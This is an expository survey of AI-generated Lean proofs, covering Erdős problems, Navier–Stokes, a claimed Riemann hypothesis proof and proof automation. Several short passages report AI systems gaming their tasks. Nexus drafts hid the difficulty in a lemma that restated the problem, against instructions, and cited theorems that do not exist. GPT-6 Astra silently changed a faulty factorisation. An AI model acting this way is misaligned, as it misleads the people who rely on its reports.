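Later systems did better in competitions. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean. In May 2026 DeepMind moved on to research problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports that its AlphaProof Nexus system solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it was given, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Two of the nine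 had been open for 56 years. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

In Nexus, a general language model drafts a proof in Lean, marking gaps with the placeholder `sorry`. Lean returns error messages, and the model revises the draft. In the full version, the model can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, and many drafts compete. Other language models rank these drafts for plausibility, clarity and novelty, because Lean can't grade an unfinished proof. Clarity therefore has some influence on the search, but Lean accepts a finished proof whether or not it is clear. AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine Erdős problems that the full version solved. A basic version, with only the language model and Lean, later solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones.

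Nexus's proof of Erdős problem 125 contains an idea that a reader can learn. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem asks whether the sums of one number from A and one from B make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N is.

The answer is no, because powers of 3 and 4 sometimes nearly coincide. For example, 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest number in A below 243 is 121, and the largest in B below 256 is 85, so the sum of two numbers below these limits is at most 206. Any other sum is at least 243, so no sum falls from 207 to 242. The proof combines gaps at many such scales to make the share arbitrarily small.

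AlphaProof could not prove the central claim whole, so the language model divided the work into lemmas, including one that finds nearly equal powers and one about the gaps there. AlphaProof proved each lemma. The language model also gave the lemmas descriptive names and wrote a plan of the argument in English. A reader learns much more from the names and the plan than from an induction on 12.

The search also exposed problems with the formal statements. For two of the nine Erdős problems, Nexus first proved a version that used the wrong notion of density. The team corrected both statements, and Nexus solved the corrected versions too. A faulty statement may be easier to prove and so more likely to appear among the successes, which means that two in nine may overstate how often formal statements are wrong. For the integer sequences, Nexus had to prove that each formal definition gave the right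 first few terms before it could start on the conjecture.

Many of its unfinished drafts moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, even when the instructions forbade this. Others relied on theorems, supposedly from the literature, that did not exist. Lean marks both kinds of gap, but a careless reader of an English proof might accept them.

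### A counterexample digested the same day

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The best arrangements known were grids, and most people expected no arrangement could do much better. Kallel and El Louadi recount that on 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample from a general-purpose reasoning model. The counterexample gives infinitely many arrangements that beat the expected limit by a factor that grows like a power of n.

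On the same day, Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin posted a short version of the proof that they had checked and digested. They traced its crucial ideas to earlier work by several mathematicians, and Sawin later calculated an explicit constant. Gowers said he would recommend the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*. The speed suggests that the five had seen the argument before the announcement. It also helped that the model had combined existing mathematical ideas that experts could recognise.

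### Ten certificates and 218 definitions

On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, most on problems that had been open for decades. Each came with a complete Lean proof that used only the three standard axioms, and OpenAI arranged for a second kernel to check the proofs independently.

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much of this material a person must read to judge whether the formal statements are faithful. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. A reader who trusts the kernel can therefore skip the proofs, which make up more than 99.7% of the code.

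The remaining text is harder to read than its length suggests, because the statement files introduce 218 definitions of their own. A reader has to compare each one with the standard notion, whereas many people have already examined Mathlib's definitions. The statement about the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, defines its own Turing machines and its own version of the complexity class NP. Local definitions are unavoidable when Mathlib lacks a concept, but Kallel and El Louadi recommend using the library's version wherever there is one. OpenAI's records list the whole release as "agent-reviewed", so they don't show that any human expert checked the statements.

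One of the ten results, a counterexample to a conjecture of Alain Connes, set off a dispute. Mathematicians can turn a group into an algebra of operators, called its von Neumann algebra, which usually loses much of the information about the group. Connes conjectured that two different groups never have the same algebra if both satisfy a rigidity condition called property (T) and, in each, every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. OpenAI's counterexample consists of two different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra.

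Within a day, a critique claimed that the groups don't satisfy the condition on conjugates. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and others found an apparent error in the critique's group theory. People then noticed that the critique looked machine-written and that its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. By 28 August, other laboratories' models had also produced counterexamples. Some participants had decided who was right by asking language models. Kallel and El Louadi found no record of an independent specialist who had read the 223-line statement and publicly confirmed that it expresses Connes's conjecture.

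They treat the condition on conjugates as still in doubt, because the critics questioned whether the lemmas behind it apply to the groups that OpenAI constructed. This seems wrong, because by their own account the formal statement includes the condition and defines it in the standard way. The kernel checks that each lemma applies where a proof uses it, so its check had already ruled out this objection.

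The other definitions are a better reason for caution. For example, Lean sorts its types into levels called universes, and the definition of property (T) considers only spaces at the same level as the group. Kallel and El Louadi say that an expert must decide whether this matters. It is probably harmless, because if a countable group lacks property (T), a fairly small space is enough to show it, and the lowest level contains a copy of every space of that size. An expert would need to make a similar argument for each of the remaining definitions, such as those of the algebra and of when two algebras count as the same.

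Kallel and El Louadi attribute the different fates of the May and August results to a shortage of such readers. Their evidence is thin, as they admit, with only two cases from one company. They also compare the May result only with the August result that caused a dispute, not with the other nine. Still, the five mathematicians who digested the unit distance proof learned how it works. A specialist who only checks the Connes statement would gain little from days of work, learning what the statement means but nothing about its proof.

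### Two different proofs about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the best-known problems in mathematics is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, its speed becoming infinite at some point in finite time. On 8 September OpenAI released a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Gamburd reports that some ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours. The proof consists of a 166-page paper and 616,000 lines of Lean, and shortly after the release nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole paper.

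Gamburd contrasts OpenAI's paper with related work that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster did in August with some help from machines. Buckmaster explained their main ideas to Terence Tao in half an hour by phone. Both proofs build on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed by hand, so experts have a starting point for understanding OpenAI's paper too.

In places, the Lean code checks a different argument from the one in the paper, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

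Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted the code, which confirms that the theorem is true but doesn't show that the original argument was wrong.

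The first mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof concerns an equation that the proof solves by breaking functions into waves. The paper's Lemma 8.6 bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of the given function, but the Lean code needs m + 5. Solving the equation can magnify a wave of frequency k by a factor of about k, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by another kᵐ. With m + 4 derivatives available, the contributions still shrink like 1/k³, just fast enough for their sum over all waves in two dimensions to be finite. The Lean proof uses 1/k⁴, which requires one more derivative.

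The second comes from the part of the paper that shows two solutions must be equal. The paper bounds a term involving pressure by citing a known theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof instead uses an easier fact about the same operation, which adds an extra term to the bound. Perhaps this was less work to formalise. The sphere packing team made a similar choice when it integrated along rectangles.

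Neither mismatch reveals a mistake in the paper. The Lean proof works with the weaker estimates, so the theorem doesn't depend on the stronger ones. But people who want to know why the fluid breaks down will read the paper, and Lean hasn't checked every argument in it. DeDeo and Duede had already described this problem, which now affects a proof of major importance.

Bastounis and colleagues explain that the usual procedure makes such mismatches likely. The AI system revises its Lean code until the code proves the theorem, using the written argument only as a guide. If the written argument contains an error, the system succeeds by finding a way around it. They also argue that no algorithm could translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so we can infer little from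 it about ordinary papers. In their own examples, GPT-6 Astra found each mismatch in about three minutes once they told it where to look, but they had to check its findings by hand.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Kallel and El Louadi had criticised the August release for omitting the number of problems attempted, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

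The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. For the rest, readers have only the written argument. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that a complete Lean proof would normally expose. In November, an AI system's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out as Lean code with no written argument.

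### Will AI systems explain their proofs?

Some mathematicians expect the number of proofs that nobody understands to keep growing. Gamburd thinks people can probably still read the Navier–Stokes paper, but he predicts proofs with so many cases and connections that no one could follow them in a lifetime. He attributes this to training, which rewards what the proof checker accepts and takes no account of readers. Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, is more worried that if machines can both find and check proofs, administrators may decide there is no need to pay people to understand them.

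An AI system's result can also be short and baffling, like Zagier's one-sentence proof. In July 2026 someone using Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture concerns when a map given by polynomials can be reversed by another such map, and a brief calculation confirms the counterexample. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tao thought it looked like a "massive miracle" when presented this way, and that he wrote his own account of it as an exercise. It also reports his impression that AI solutions often lead to fewer seminars and collaborations than human ones, partly because the people who prompted the model can't answer questions about the result. Grant Sanderson, who makes videos explaining mathematics, says that when an AI generates a proof, the problem of how to explain it is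 always still unsolved.

Others expect AI to help explain proofs as well as write them. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that mathematicians who worked with Nexus understood their problems better after reading its attempts, even the failed ones, because a formal draft shows which steps are missing. In one case Nexus proved a faster convergence rate for an optimisation method, the team published the proof in ordinary mathematical language, and other researchers have since extended the result. The developers were reporting on their own collaborators, and did not test anyone's understanding.

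Like the Navier–Stokes paper, an AI-written explanation may not describe the proof that Lean checked. Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating the Lean code back into English doesn't solve this, because someone then has to check the translation. This objection is serious if people want the English text to count as verified, but it matters less if they want to understand the theorem, because readers who can use an explanation to write their own proof no longer need it to match the original.

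Developers could also change what they reward. Nexus already ranks unfinished drafts partly by clarity, but another language model judges the drafts, and its ratings of clarity may differ from a person's. Park would rather pay people to explain the proofs, through "comprehension residencies" at mathematical institutes. Residents would reconstruct and simplify important machine-made proofs, and have to produce an explanation instead of a publication.

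## The Riemann hypothesis proof released only as Lean code

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had come with a 166-page paper, but Alpöge published only a four-page note and 175,187 Lean files, which contain about 17 million lines and almost no comments. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier 2026) reports that Claude had also helped draft a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and Alpöge decided not to publish it. He admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

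### What the theorem states

For a complex number s with real part greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and a standard method extends it to every other complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. Mathlib already contained this statement as a short definition, which Sutherland (2026) reprints in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

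Under the definition, the Riemann hypothesis is that every s where the zeta function is zero has real part ½, except the values −2(n + 1) for natural numbers n. In Lean n starts at 0, so these are −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition also excludes s = 1, because the zeta function becomes infinite there but its Lean version must still have a value.

The zeros matter because they determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that people can predict how common primes are on average, and that if the hypothesis is true, the actual count is always close to the prediction. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is 78,628, an error of 130. The hypothesis implies that the error at x is never much larger than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

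Alpöge's code also proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …. It doesn't cover the broader families of functions that people often include in the "generalized" Riemann hypothesis.

### The idea behind the proof

In the note, Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, one builds a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, as (x − 1)² is zero twice at x = 1. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero m times at each of N solutions, N is at most d/m.

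Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for the ordinary whole numbers. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a highly symmetric function on one group into a highly symmetric function on another. The number of lifts grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum up to a million needs on the order of a thousand lifts.

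Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), explains how the rest works. It begins with a weighted sum over primes, minus its expected size:

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

The sum runs over the whole numbers n up to y, Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to G(y). A zero with real part ½ adds a wave whose height grows like √y, and if all the zeros have real part ½, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of a constant. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave whose height grows like y^0.6, which would eventually exceed any fixed multiple of √y.

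An upper limit is enough to exclude such a wave, because a wave has crests as well as troughs. The proof establishes an upper limit only slightly larger than √y for certain positive combinations of sums like G(y). The limit holds for all y from Y to Y^(3/2), for example from 10,000 to a million, for some arbitrarily large values of Y. This rules out zeros with real part greater than ½. The zeros are symmetric about the line with real part ½, so there are none to the left of it either.

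Specialists already understood this way of locating the zeros from an upper bound on sums. The hard part is proving the bound, which requires the theta lifts and much other modern number theory.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his Xena blog, with four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. Torres (2026) lists them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*: does the Lean statement mean the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematical language, do the files compile, do they really prove that statement, and does the proof rely on a kernel bug?

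Buzzard's examples show how hard the first question can be. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacked. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. The question was easy for the Riemann hypothesis. Its Lean statement is a few lines long, it was in Mathlib before Alpöge's proof existed, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.

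Compiling the code required a large computer but no mathematical judgement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled all 175,187 files without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. But Lean code can compile without proving what it appears to prove. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by an author who goes by Sonny, presents seven tiny Lean files that all compile, although five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and another treats 1 as a prime number.

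The six faulty files show why the other checks are needed. Two use an extra axiom or a placeholder, which `#print axioms` reveals. One makes Lean skip the kernel during compilation, so someone has to recheck the finished proof with the kernel. The other three contain altered definitions. Every kernel accepts them because they are valid proofs of something else, so only a reader who looks at the statement and its definitions will notice the change.

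The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. By 18:17 UTC Sutherland had also replayed every file through the kernel, with no rejections. Maier notes that some of the code uses tactics that bypass Lean's usual earlier checks, which leaves the kernel as the only safeguard.

To answer Buzzard's third question, volunteers wrote a separate file that states the theorems and imports only Mathlib. Two tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly those statements, so it can't have used an easier function in place of the zeta function. Sutherland also checked that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

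The last question had become more pressing during 2026, when AI models began finding bugs in Lean's kernel. Several checkers written independently of the kernel accepted the proof, including nanoda, which took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Their agreement is good evidence but not conclusive, since one of that year's bugs had caused both Lean's kernel and nanoda to accept an invalid proof. It also can't settle doubts about Lean's logic, because all the checkers implement that logic.

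Joachim Breitner had just created con-leche to deal with both problems. It comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. It accepted the Riemann proof in just over three minutes. Breitner (2026) adds in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped to write the proof. This connection doesn't undermine the results, because people can check them without trusting Claude. Dozens of people compiled the code themselves and got the same exported proof, and anyone with a big enough computer can run the checkers on it.

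### Confidence before explanation

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct and addressed each of Buzzard's four questions. A few slow runs, including comparator's final kernel checks, were still going the next morning, but little depended on them because Lean's kernel had already accepted every file separately and the independent checkers had accepted the whole proof.

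Maier writes that at that point nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof. The communities could still be confident in it because people had to judge only the statement, and programs could check the rest. By contrast, the dispute over OpenAI's counterexample to Connes's conjecture had lasted for weeks, partly because its statement introduced unfamiliar definitions. People also didn't have to consider Alpöge's motives, although he announced the proof a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut.

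A rival proof, also of the generalized hypothesis but written without AI, appeared on the same day. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that Brian Conrad had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had contacted him about problems they had found in it with the help of AI models. That left the Lean proof as the only one of the two that mathematicians could rely on, though they couldn't read it.

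Mathematicians could use the certified theorem at once. Yates points out that they have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of these now hold without the "if". Within two days, volunteers derived one such result in Lean by combining Alpöge's theorem with an existing formal proof. The result was Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be.

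None of this answers the complaint that such a proof leaves people nothing to share or understand. In September, after the Navier–Stokes announcement, *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) had already asked whether AI was about to leave mathematics "solved", as many say of chess.

### Tao's ordering

On the day of the release, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed three new results in decreasing order of how "digested" they were.

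The first concerns the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with a lot of help from AI, had written a human-readable proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time with no outside force. The second, by Alpöge and Buckmaster, shows the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, whereas OpenAI's September result needed an outside force. Tao found that paper technically readable and its strategy broadly clear. It computes an approximate solution numerically and then proves that an exact one lies nearby, an approach experts had expected. But he thought it still needed work before it was a properly written proof.

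The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came last because it existed only as Lean code. Tao expected people to need some time to digest it, but saw an advantage in having a human author they could ask for help.

Because all three results have Lean proofs, they differ much more in how well people understand them than in how certain they are. Alpöge worked on all three, so having a mathematician involved doesn't by itself make a proof easy to understand. It seems to have mattered more that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a plan experts already had in mind.

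### Maps of the files and a guide with thirteen gaps

The first attempts to understand the proof were maps of its structure. Naskręcki's atlas, which already contained results before midnight on 20 November, divides the argument into 14 components and links them to 107 places in the Lean code. Its most useful feature is a pair of cuts. Someone took the closing part of the proof, assumed the upper limit on the prime sums, and had the kernel check that part alone. Readers can therefore study how the limit implies the theorem, and be sure that this half is complete, without knowing anything about theta lifts.

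*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is an interactive map of every file. It counts 17,374,215 lines, but the longest chain of imports between files has only 203 links, so the proof is much wider than it is deep. The map also labels each file with a field of mathematics. These labels are unreliable, since the program that assigned them matched a language model's labels only about half the time.

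Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo, tried to explain the argument in prose. He posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, written with Claude and two other AI systems and limited to the zeta function. As Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from two simpler estimates and an upper bound, which he calls (M), on a weighted sum over prime powers. It proves the two estimates from published theorems and reduces (M) to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, none of which it proves outright.

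The guide gives a reader thirteen specific things to find out instead of 17 million lines to search. The reader can also trust any hypothesis that Lean has already proved and read on. But somebody first has to confirm that the classical wording means the same as the Lean version. This is Buzzard's first question again, and this time Mathlib has no ready-made statement for comparison.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

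Volunteers also tried to shrink the code in a project called rh-trim, which Jay (2026) describes in the Chinese news article *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. The volunteers found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools it needs, many of them well-established theories that nobody had yet put into Mathlib. Deleting everything the theorems didn't use would have saved at most about 8%, and the volunteers never got the trimmed version to compile.

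On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a complete rewriting that he had made with colleagues and Claude. It comes in two editions:

| Edition | Files | Lines of code | Lines including comments and blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 175,187 | about 15 million | 17.4 million |
| Readable | 801 | about 300,000 | 477,000 |
| Compact | 792 | about 76,000 | 113,000 |

Both prove the same five theorems as the original. By the next day the compact edition had passed a full comparator run with six kernels on Rubinstein's machines, so the theorem no longer depended on the checks left unfinished on 22 November.

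The compact edition has about 1/200 as many lines of code as the original. Since deleting unused code saved so little, nearly all of the reduction must have come from shorter proofs. The final argument alone had taken about a million lines, roughly thirteen times as many as the whole compact proof. So the original's length is a poor measure of how hard the theorem is. Thomas Bloom, who helped digest OpenAI's unit distance proof, had said that the 250,000 pages surprised him more than the claim itself.

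The proof is now about as long as the handwritten code of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which puts it within the range of what people have studied before. An ordinary 12-core computer can build the compact edition in an hour or two, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. This makes it practical for anyone to change an assumption and see what breaks.

However, fewer lines don't make a proof easier to follow. Sernau's team wrote the compact edition to be as short as possible, while the edition they intended for readers is four times as long and includes explanations and a navigation guide. Jay estimates that the compact edition would fill under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, assuming the same number of pages per line as in the original. That is probably too low, because each line of a compressed proof tends to cover more of the argument.

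It is also unclear how much any person learned from the rewriting, because Claude took part in it and a model can shorten a proof without anyone being able to explain the result.

Other mathematicians have started to build on the proof. On 1 December Jack Thorne, a number theorist at Cambridge, gave a talk about it to hundreds of mathematicians, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The next day Olga Holtz posted *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), which draws on the original code, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. It gives a short derivation of the theorem from an upper bound on an average of a prime sum, which needs to be sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. Holtz gathers what remains to be proved in the part that uses theta lifts into a single estimate, but she doesn't derive the arithmetic bound it requires.

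After twelve days, people could outline the whole proof and explain in detail how the bound on primes leads to the theorem. Both Rubinstein's guide and Holtz's paper still leave steps in the argument for the bound unproved. Nobody seems to have read the whole proof in any edition.

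## Automation inside human-written proof libraries

In *Proofs and the tools they use*, Macbeth (2025) recalls a nightmare that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich described in 2023, in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in a million lines that no human can understand. Claude's proof had 17 million lines. But people also write proofs containing steps they have never read. When someone types `simp` or `grind` in Lean, a program works out part of the proof, and the author rarely has a reason to read the result.

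### What common tactics leave for a reader

The tactic `simp` simplifies a goal by rewriting. Tan explains that it applies lemmas from a large set tagged for the purpose, as many times as it can. A script that uses plain `simp` doesn't show the reader which lemmas it used. An author who wants to show them can write `simp only` with an explicit list, and *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) describes a variant that prints the list. People used to list lemmas mainly to save computing time. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) reports that this is now much less necessary, and that plain `simp` is easier to maintain because nobody has to copy a change in the tagged set into hundreds of separate lists.

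The `lia` tactic and the older `omega` prove statements about whole numbers that involve only addition, comparison, and multiplication or division by fixed numbers. Either can show that no whole numbers satisfy 4a + 6b = 2c + 1. A person would explain that the left side is even and the right side is odd. The proof script contains only the tactic's name, though a reader who knows what the tactic covers can easily look for the reason.

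`aesop` and `grind` search more widely. *crush* (He, Zhang and Gupta, 2026) describes `aesop` as exploring a tree of possible steps, the most promising first, using a set of rules that users can extend. `grind` assumes that the goal is false and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. It tracks which expressions must be equal, applies tagged lemmas when a matching expression appears, splits the problem into cases, and passes arithmetic to special solvers. Its path is hard to predict, and *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind* (Wang, Chess and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of four models built to predict the right case split from features available beforehand did better than chance.

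All these tactics give the kernel a proof term to check. `native_decide` instead compiles and runs a program that decides whether the statement is true, and accepts the answer without having the kernel repeat the computation. Users then have to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and Lean records this as an extra axiom. In *Vibe Proving* (West, 2025), a discussion among Lean users about AI-written proofs, Martin Dvořák was happy to accept a proof found by any means if it depended only on the three standard axioms, which excludes proofs that use `native_decide`.

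### One inequality and its certificate

For any real numbers a, b and c, ab + bc + ca is at most a² + b² + c². Lean can prove this with one call to `nlinarith`:

```
example (a b c : ℝ) : a*b + b*c + c*a ≤ a^2 + b^2 + c^2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b), sq_nonneg (b - c), sq_nonneg (c - a)]
```

The three hints in brackets are the facts that (a − b)², (b − c)² and (c − a)² are never negative. `nlinarith` assumes that the inequality fails, multiplies pairs of inequalities from its list, and adds the products to that list. It then treats every expression like ab or a² as a separate unknown and looks for a weighted sum of the inequalities that reduces to 0 < 0. A simpler tactic, `linarith`, does this last step. *The Lean mathematical library* describes a version of `linarith` based on Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes one unknown at a time.

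The weights are the certificate. Here they are 2 for the assumption that the inequality fails and 1 for each hint:

- 2(a² + b² + c² − ab − bc − ca) < 0
- (a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)² ≥ 0

If you expand the squares, the two left sides turn out to be the same expression, which can't be both negative and non-negative. A person would put it in one line:

a² + b² + c² − ab − bc − ca = ½[(a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)²] ≥ 0.

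This also shows that the two sides of the original inequality are equal only when a = b = c. The Lean call keeps nearly all of the argument because its author supplied the squares.

The same expression equals ¼(a + b − 2c)² + ¾(a − b)², so `nlinarith` can also prove the theorem with those two squares as hints. Lean accepts both calls, but the second proof treats c differently from a and b even though the theorem is symmetric in all three, and the script leaves out the weights ¼ and ¾.

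Sometimes the tactic finds the main idea itself. For example, if a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1, then a + b ≤ 1 + ab, and `nlinarith` can prove this without hints by multiplying 1 − a by 1 − b. The whole argument is that (1 − a)(1 − b) is not negative, but the script doesn't include this step.

### How a hammer works

A hammer is a tool that sends a goal from a proof assistant to outside automated provers and rebuilds their answer as a checked proof. The best known is Isabelle's Sledgehammer. Bartl, Blanchette and Nipkow (2025), in *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL*, divide its work into six steps:

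1. It picks out a few hundred lemmas that look relevant to the goal.
2. It translates the goal and these lemmas into the simpler logics that the outside provers use.
3. It runs several provers, such as E, Vampire and cvc5.
4. If one of them finds a proof, it notes which lemmas the proof used and tries to manage with fewer.
5. It usually throws away the rest of the proof and gives the remaining lemmas to `metis`, a small prover inside Isabelle, which finds its own proof and passes every step through Isabelle's kernel.
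6. It tries out alternative ways of finishing and offers the user the fastest.

In their illustration, Sledgehammer selects 512 lemmas, E's proof uses three, two turn out to be enough, and `metis` finishes in 23 milliseconds.

For a real example, take the claim that X is the union of Y and Z exactly when X contains both of them and lies inside every other set that does. Sledgehammer's answer is a single line:

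```
by (metis equalityI Un_least Un_upper1 Un_upper2)
```

The names refer to four lemmas: two sets are equal if each contains the other, a union lies inside any set that contains both its parts, a union contains its first part, and a union contains its second part. A reader who looks these up could probably write the proof. The line doesn't show how the lemmas fit together, and with less familiar lemmas, figuring that out can take most of the effort.

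The finished script doesn't mention Sledgehammer. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) describes a new style of proving that resulted from the tool, in which the user mainly states goals and leaves the proofs to Sledgehammer. The proofs it finds often surprise even advanced users, according to *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019).

Developers have measured how often such tools succeed:

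| Tool | Goals tested | Share proved and checked |
|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer, 2010 | 1,240 goals from Isabelle theories | 48% |
| Sledgehammer, 2025 | 5,000 goals from the Archive of Formal Proofs | 64% |
| LeanHammer, 2025 | 500 theorems from Mathlib | 30% |
| `grind`, 2026 | 754 goals, mostly from program verification | 85% |
| crush, 2026 | The same 754 goals | 92% |

These rates don't show which tool is better, because the tools were tested on very different goals. Many of the Isabelle goals are small steps within a proof, while LeanHammer had to prove whole theorems. Sledgehammer also ran without some of its usual methods in the 2025 test.

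A hammer can fail even when it has the right lemmas. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes LeanHammer, which uses a trained language model to choose lemmas. The hammer proved 16.9% of the theorems without lemmas from the model and 30.1% with them. When the researchers supplied exactly the lemmas used in the human proof and tried every variant of the tool, it proved 43.0%. Some of the remaining theorems needed induction or arithmetic, which the provers behind LeanHammer don't support, and others used features of Lean's logic that don't translate well.

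### How much of the libraries rests on automation

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, counted the tactics in a February 2026 copy of Mathlib. About 45% of the theorems have proofs written with tactics, and for the rest the author wrote the proof term directly. The tactic proofs contain 325,454 steps. The most common tactic, `rw`, accounts for 16.9% of the steps and requires the author to name the equation to rewrite with. `simp` is second at 11.2%, or 15.6% including the related tactics `simpa` and `simp_rw`.

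No wide-ranging search tactic is among the fifteen most common tactics, so `grind`, `aesop` and `nlinarith` each account for at most 1.2% of steps. Most automation in Mathlib is therefore rewriting with tagged lemmas.

Counting steps probably understates how much the computer does. A single `simp` may replace a page of rewriting, and 39.2% of the tactic proofs consist of one step, though in some of these the author names the lemma. *Growing Mathlib* reports that Lean spends about 14% of Mathlib's compile time on `simp` and 7% on other tactics. Some automation never appears in the script. In 2019 many of Mathlib's definitions called a search tactic by default to prove "obvious" properties, so authors didn't have to mention them. Li and colleagues found that Lean inserted 74.2% of the links between declarations, and these links are invisible in the source code. Many are bookkeeping that no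 mathematician would write down, such as which addition the plus sign in a + 0 refers to.

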